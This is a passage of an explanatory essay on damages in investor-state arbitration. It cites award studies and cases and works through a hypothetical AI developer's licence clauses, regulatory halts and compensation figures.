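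PwC's *International Arbitration Damages Study* (2023) covers 181 public awards from 1990 to 2022, most of them in investment treaty cases. Claimants relied mainly on future income in 64% of the cases. Tribunals relied mainly on it in 46%, and used the money the investor had spent in 31%. Tribunals that rejected the income method typically did so because the business was new or had too short a record.

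*The Assessment and Calculation of Damages in Treaty-based ISDS* (Bonnitcha, Alvarez-Zárate and colleagues, 2025) covers the 24 published treaty awards on compensation from 2022 to 2024. Ten used future income and only three used sunk costs. In another three, the state had breached the treaty but paid nothing. Sunk costs are more common in commercial arbitration. Queen Mary University of London's *Damages awards in international commercial arbitration* (2020) covers 180 confidential awards, in which sunk costs were the measure for 63% of claims. Part of the gap arises because commercial claimants often just want a bill paid.

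The average award rose from $25 million in 1994–2003 to $256 million in 2014–2023, according to UNCTAD's *Compensation and Damages in Investor-State Dispute Settlement Proceedings* (2024). A few very large awards pull the average up. In PwC's sample, about 65% were below $50 million and 6% were above $1 billion. Investors who won damages received about 40% of what they had claimed. In the year to June 2026, 70% of the cases that ICSID tribunals decided ended without damages, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026).

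Compensation can depend more on what the tribunal assumes would have happened without the breach than on the valuation method. In *Antin v. Spain* (2018), one of the solar cases, the tribunal accepted that Spain could change its tariffs but held that it had gone too far by replacing the whole scheme. The investors claimed the income they would have earned if the old tariffs had continued. Bonnitcha and colleagues object that the tribunal never asked how much of that income Spain could lawfully have removed through a milder reform. If an investor lost $50 million, and a lawful reform would have cost it $20 million, the breach caused only $30 million of the loss.

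In *Tethyan v. Pakistan* (2019), the tribunal awarded $4.1 billion for a copper and gold mine that had not been built. It assumed that Pakistan would have agreed to royalties that suited the company, although Pakistan was free to ask for more.

The investor must also prove that the income was likely. The International Law Commission, the UN body that set out the general rules on state responsibility, expects lost profits to have "sufficient certainty", which investors normally show with contracts or a trading record. In *Metalclad*, where the landfill had never opened, the tribunal refused to estimate profits and awarded what the company had spent, about $16.7 million. In *Tecmed*, the landfill had operated for little more than two years. The company's expert valued it at $52 million using discounted cash flow. The tribunal rejected that method and calculated $5.5 million from the purchase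 price, later spending and two years' profit.

### The investment and the licence

Suppose a foreign developer spends $2 billion to enter a country's market, with $1.4 billion going to a data centre and $600 million to adapting, testing and launching its model. It expects to earn $600 million a year after running costs, and for simplicity those costs stop whenever sales stop. The treaty between the host country and the developer's home state favours the investor because it promises fair and equitable treatment without defining it further, includes national treatment and has no security exception.

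The regulator grants a two-year licence from 1 January 2028, with these five clauses:

> 1. *Purpose.* This licence permits the developer to sell Model Z. The regulator may use its powers under this licence only to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems.
>
> 2. *Reservation.* The regulator may add, tighten or replace conditions at any time, under any law then in force, if it reasonably considers this necessary for the purpose in clause 1. It must give written reasons and treat comparable licensees alike. The developer bears the cost of complying.
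>
> 3. *Triggers.* If Model Z scores 45% or more on the network test, the developer must stop selling it until the regulator confirms that its safeguards are adequate. This is a minimum duty. The regulator does not accept a danger merely because no trigger covers it.
>
> 4. *Term.* This licence ends on 31 December 2029. The developer has no right to renewal.
>
> 5. *Emergency.* If Model Z could cause severe harm before the regulator could act under clause 2, the regulator may suspend or restrict it at once. The order must describe the evidence and ends after 72 hours unless the regulator has asked a court to extend it.

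Over two years the developer would earn $1.2 billion, less than it spent, so it must be counting on a renewal, the resale value of the data centre, or both.

Each of the three tests begins on 1 November 2028. By then the developer has earned $500 million, and the licence has 14 months left.

### The model crosses a trigger

The developer gives Model Z new tools, and its score on the network test rises to 47%. Sales stop for five months while the developer builds better safeguards, and the developer loses $250 million.

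The claim should fail because of clause 3. A tribunal that protects only specific commitments would find none, because the licence stated that sales would stop at this score. A tribunal that also protects the essential features of the general rules would probably reject the claim too, since the trigger was one of those features and the regulator applied it as written.

The developer would have a stronger case if it challenged how officials applied the trigger. It might show that the regulator used a harder set of networks than the published one, or left a competing model with a score of 48% on sale. It might also complain of delay if the safeguards were ready after five months but the regulator took another three to review them and could not explain why. The developer would have lost $400 million over the eight months, but only the last $150 million would be the regulator's fault. Bonnitcha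 and colleagues would limit the award to that part, a principle they take from *Kruck v. Spain* (2022). A tribunal that treated the whole eight months as one unfair measure might award much more.

### A danger that no trigger covers

In the second test, hospital researchers find that Model Z can guide an untrained person through making a toxin. The licence has no trigger for this. The regulator's own testers confirm the finding the same day, and the regulator suspends the model that evening. It applies to a court within 72 hours, and the court keeps the suspension in place for a month. The regulator then uses clause 2 to require identity checks for users who ask about toxins, which reduces the developer's income by 10% for the remaining 13 months. The developer loses $50 million during the suspension and $65 million afterwards.

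Clause 5 covers the suspension, and clause 2 covers the new condition. The second half of clause 3 also helps because it prevents the developer from arguing that the regulator had listed every danger it would act on.

Under the stricter reading, the claim fails because there was no commitment. Under the broader reading, the developer would argue that the triggers were the core of the scheme, as the guaranteed tariff was in Spain. But the developer would still keep 90% of its income after the first month, and the regulator has changed only one condition of a licence that allowed for changes. The state would probably win here too, though less certainly, because the tribunal would examine the evidence and consider whether a milder measure would have worked.

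The state could lose on procedure if the regulator kept the model off sale for ten days without going to court. UNCTAD cites the International Law Commission's view that payment for breach of a procedural duty should not leave the injured party better off than proper procedure would have. If a judge would have extended the order anyway, the breach cost the developer almost nothing. If a judge would have ended it on the third day, the developer lost seven days' income, or about $11.5 million. The small award in *Bilcon* and the nil award in *Eco Oro* suggest that tribunals can apply this limit. In *Bilcon*, according to Brattle's *Bilcon of Delaware et al v. Government of Canada*, the tribunal based its $7 million award on earlier sales of shares in the project and the money already invested. Brattle's own expert had advised Canada in the case.

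### A ban that favours a local rival

In the third test, a new government cancels the licence "for reasons of AI security". In the same week it licenses a local company's model, which scored worse than Model Z on every safety test. A minister tells a rally that the country's hospitals should buy from their own people.

The state probably loses, and the licence it issued helps the developer. Clause 1 allows the regulator to act only to reduce harm, and clause 2 requires it to treat comparable licensees alike. The choice between the two readings hardly matters, because discrimination and arbitrary treatment breach the treaty even without a promise to the investor. A tribunal applying the stricter reading could also treat clauses 1 and 2 as a specific commitment to this developer.

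Canada lost a similar case. S.D. Myers, an American company, wanted to treat Canadian waste containing PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, in the United States. Canada closed the border to the waste for about 16 months and gave environmental reasons. The NAFTA tribunal's *Second Partial Award* restates its earlier finding that the closure was mainly meant to protect Canadian waste companies. The tribunal held that Canada had breached national treatment and the minimum standard of treatment, but had not expropriated the business. S.D. Myers claimed $53 million and received C$6.9 million in damages and costs, according to Global Affairs Canada.

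Such claims can also fail completely. L1bre, which had a ten-year concession to install digital meters in Mexico City's taxis, alleged that officials suspended the concession because of a "political change" and that the government then launched its own system. The investors claimed more than $2.1 billion, and the tribunal dismissed all their claims on 26 March 2026, according to Aceris Law's *Investment Arbitration in Mexico* (2026). One arbitrator, Charles Poncet, disagreed and thought that the award had not weighed both sides' accusations of wrongdoing cautiously enough (*Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator Charles Poncet*, 2026). The AI developer would need better evidence than a suspicious sequence of events, and the safety scores and the minister's speech would provide it.

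### From $500 million to $3.7 billion

Suppose the developer could sell its data centre for $1 billion on the day the government cancels the licence. The table treats each full year's income as arriving at the end of that year and uses a discount rate of 10%.

| What the tribunal counts | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the 14 months left | $600m ÷ 1.1, plus $100m ÷ 1.1^(14/12) | $635 million |
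| Income for ten years | $600m × 6.145, the sum of 1 ÷ 1.1^n for years 1 to 10 | $3,687 million |
| All money spent | $1.4bn + $0.6bn | $2,000 million |
| Money spent, less the data centre's resale value | $2.0bn − $1.0bn | $1,000 million |
| The same, less income already earned | $1.0bn − $0.5bn | $500 million |

The developer will ask for the ten-year figure of $3.7 billion, arguing that nobody spends $2 billion to earn $1.2 billion, so both sides must have expected renewals. That argument has some merit, but 83% of the $3.7 billion comes from years for which the developer had no licence. Ten years of sales would also require several new models and new chips, and the calculation leaves out their cost. The developer would also keep the data centre, even though the ten-year figure already includes everything the building could earn in that time.

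The tribunal should therefore stop counting lost income at 31 December 2029, because even without the breach the licence would have ended then, with no right to renewal. An arbitrator sympathetic to the developer might add something for the lost chance of renewal. If that chance was worth a quarter of the later income, the award would be about $1.4 billion.

The short term also makes compensation less sensitive to the discount rate, which leaves the experts less to argue about. In *P&ID v. Nigeria*, a contract case, the arbitrators used a rate of 2.65%, roughly the return on US government bonds, for a gas plant that nobody had built. They awarded $6.6 billion, which an English court later set aside because of the investor's fraud. At 2.65%, the ten-year figure rises to $5.2 billion. Bonnitcha and colleagues want tribunals to look at *hurdle rates*, the minimum returns that companies demand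 before they invest, which tend to be higher than the rates tribunals choose. At 20%, the ten-year figure falls to $2.5 billion. The 14-month figure stays between $580 million and $680 million at either rate.

A tribunal might base compensation on sunk costs if it considers ten months of sales too short a record. Awarding the full $2 billion would be too generous, because the developer would have both its money and its data centre. It is less clear whether the tribunal should deduct the $500 million of earlier income. The deduction makes sense if the aim is to put the developer where it would have been had it never invested, but it is harder to justify if the aim is to undo the breach, because the developer earned that money before the government broke any rule.

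An award of between $500 million and $1 billion seems most likely. The developer has a duty to limit its loss, so if it could rent out the idle computers for $150 million a year, the 14-month figure would fall to $476 million. But tribunals usually allow compound interest, and at 5% a year an award of $635 million would grow to about $810 million if the state paid after five years.

An award of $3.7 billion would be close to the one against Pakistan. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) counts 143 cases, out of 1,401, in which investors sought more than $1 billion. But only 1% of ICSID arbitrations have ended in an award above $1 billion, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics* (2025).

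Better treaties would narrow the range. UNCTAD suggests that states could agree to exclude projected income beyond one or three years. A three-year limit would reduce the ten-year figure to about $1.5 billion. To discourage inflated claims, the 2021 treaty between Colombia and Spain has the tribunal deduct 2% of the difference between the claim and the award if the investor wins less than half of what it claimed. A developer that claimed $3,687 million and won $635 million would have $61 million deducted.

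Reforming all treaties at once is slow. In 2023 the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, proposed capping awards at the amount invested, but the 2024 draft dropped the cap. In July 2026 the commission adopted eleven rules on matters such as evidence and costs, and work on other provisions continues, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026).

### The same tests without the clauses

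Removing one clause at a time shows how much each is worth to the state.

| Clause removed | Test most affected | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The new danger | The state finds it harder to show that it used its powers as the licence intended. It still loses the third test. |
| Reservation | The new danger | The identity checks look like a condition the developer never accepted. A tribunal that protects general rules might award some of the $65 million. |
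| Triggers | The crossed trigger | The regulator has to justify stopping sales from scratch, and the $250 million depends on its evidence. |
| Term | The local rival | The developer has no end date to overcome, so the award could rise from $635 million towards $3.7 billion. |
| Emergency | The new danger | The regulator may have no power to act that evening. A national court could annul the order, as happened to Hesse's order against RWE, and the $50 million is at risk. |

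If the licence had none of the five clauses, a tribunal that insists on a specific commitment would probably still reject the first two claims, because the licence's silence is not such a commitment. The clauses therefore protect the state mainly before tribunals that do not require one. The exception is the term clause, which gives any tribunal a reason to stop counting losses when the term ends, although it cannot protect a government that discriminates from liability.

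The reservation clause can also reduce the third award. If the new government could lawfully have required both companies to run the identity checks, at a cost of 10% of their income, the developer would have earned $540 million a year without the breach, and the 14-month award would fall to about $571 million. Antin's tribunal skipped this step, so the state's lawyers should raise it and support it with figures.

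### Should the statute offer payment?

A state can also decide in advance to pay companies for some losses, whether or not a tribunal would require it. When the British government orders the killing of poultry in a bird flu outbreak, it pays farmers for the healthy birds but not for those already sick or dead. This gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak early.

AI developers face a similar choice. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may expect to lose $50 million a month if it tells the regulator. A promise to cover part of that loss would give it less reason to stay silent. Payment by statute can also keep a rule in force during a dispute, as in *Monsanto*, and it is fairer when the regulator turns out to be wrong. If testers later found that Model Z could not help anyone make the toxin, one company would have lost $50 million for a precaution meant to protect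 everyone.

However, a company that knows the state will pay has less reason to be careful. Suppose the developer could sell a riskier version of Model Z that would earn $650 million a year but had a one-in-five chance of a six-month halt. Its expected income would be $585 million, so the developer would choose the safer version, which earns $600 million. If the state covered the whole loss from a halt, the riskier version would bring in $650 million with or without one, and the developer would choose it instead.

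A general scheme would also pay companies that have no claim. In the first test, the developer would receive $250 million for a halt it accepted when it took the licence, and domestic competitors would want the same. If five developers had to stop sales for a month, the bill could reach $250 million, and a finance minister might press the regulator to wait. Poorer countries could not afford such a scheme. According to a United Nations report, three Australian mining companies are seeking $37 billion from the Congo, nearly three times the country's output in 2021.

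A scheme would not prevent treaty claims either. A tribunal should deduct whatever the state has already paid, but it would not have to accept the statute's formula. Once a dispute exists, the state can ask the company to drop its claim in return for payment, which is safer than asking for a waiver in the licence. Bonnitcha and colleagues propose that if a state interferes with a contract, a treaty award should not exceed what the investor could have recovered under that contract. A state could then write a payment formula into an agreement with each developer. However, tribunals are not bound to follow this proposal, and a formula that covered the third test would let a government discriminate as long as it paid.

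The case for compensation is strongest when the regulator made a mistake and the developer did not. A statute could require the state to pay half of the income a developer loses under an emergency order if independent testers later find that the danger did not exist, provided that the developer had disclosed everything it knew. In the second test, a false alarm would cost the state $25 million. The developer would still bear half the loss, so it would have a reason to prevent alarms. The money should come from the treasury rather than the regulator's budget, because officials may be slow to admit mistakes that their agency has to pay for.
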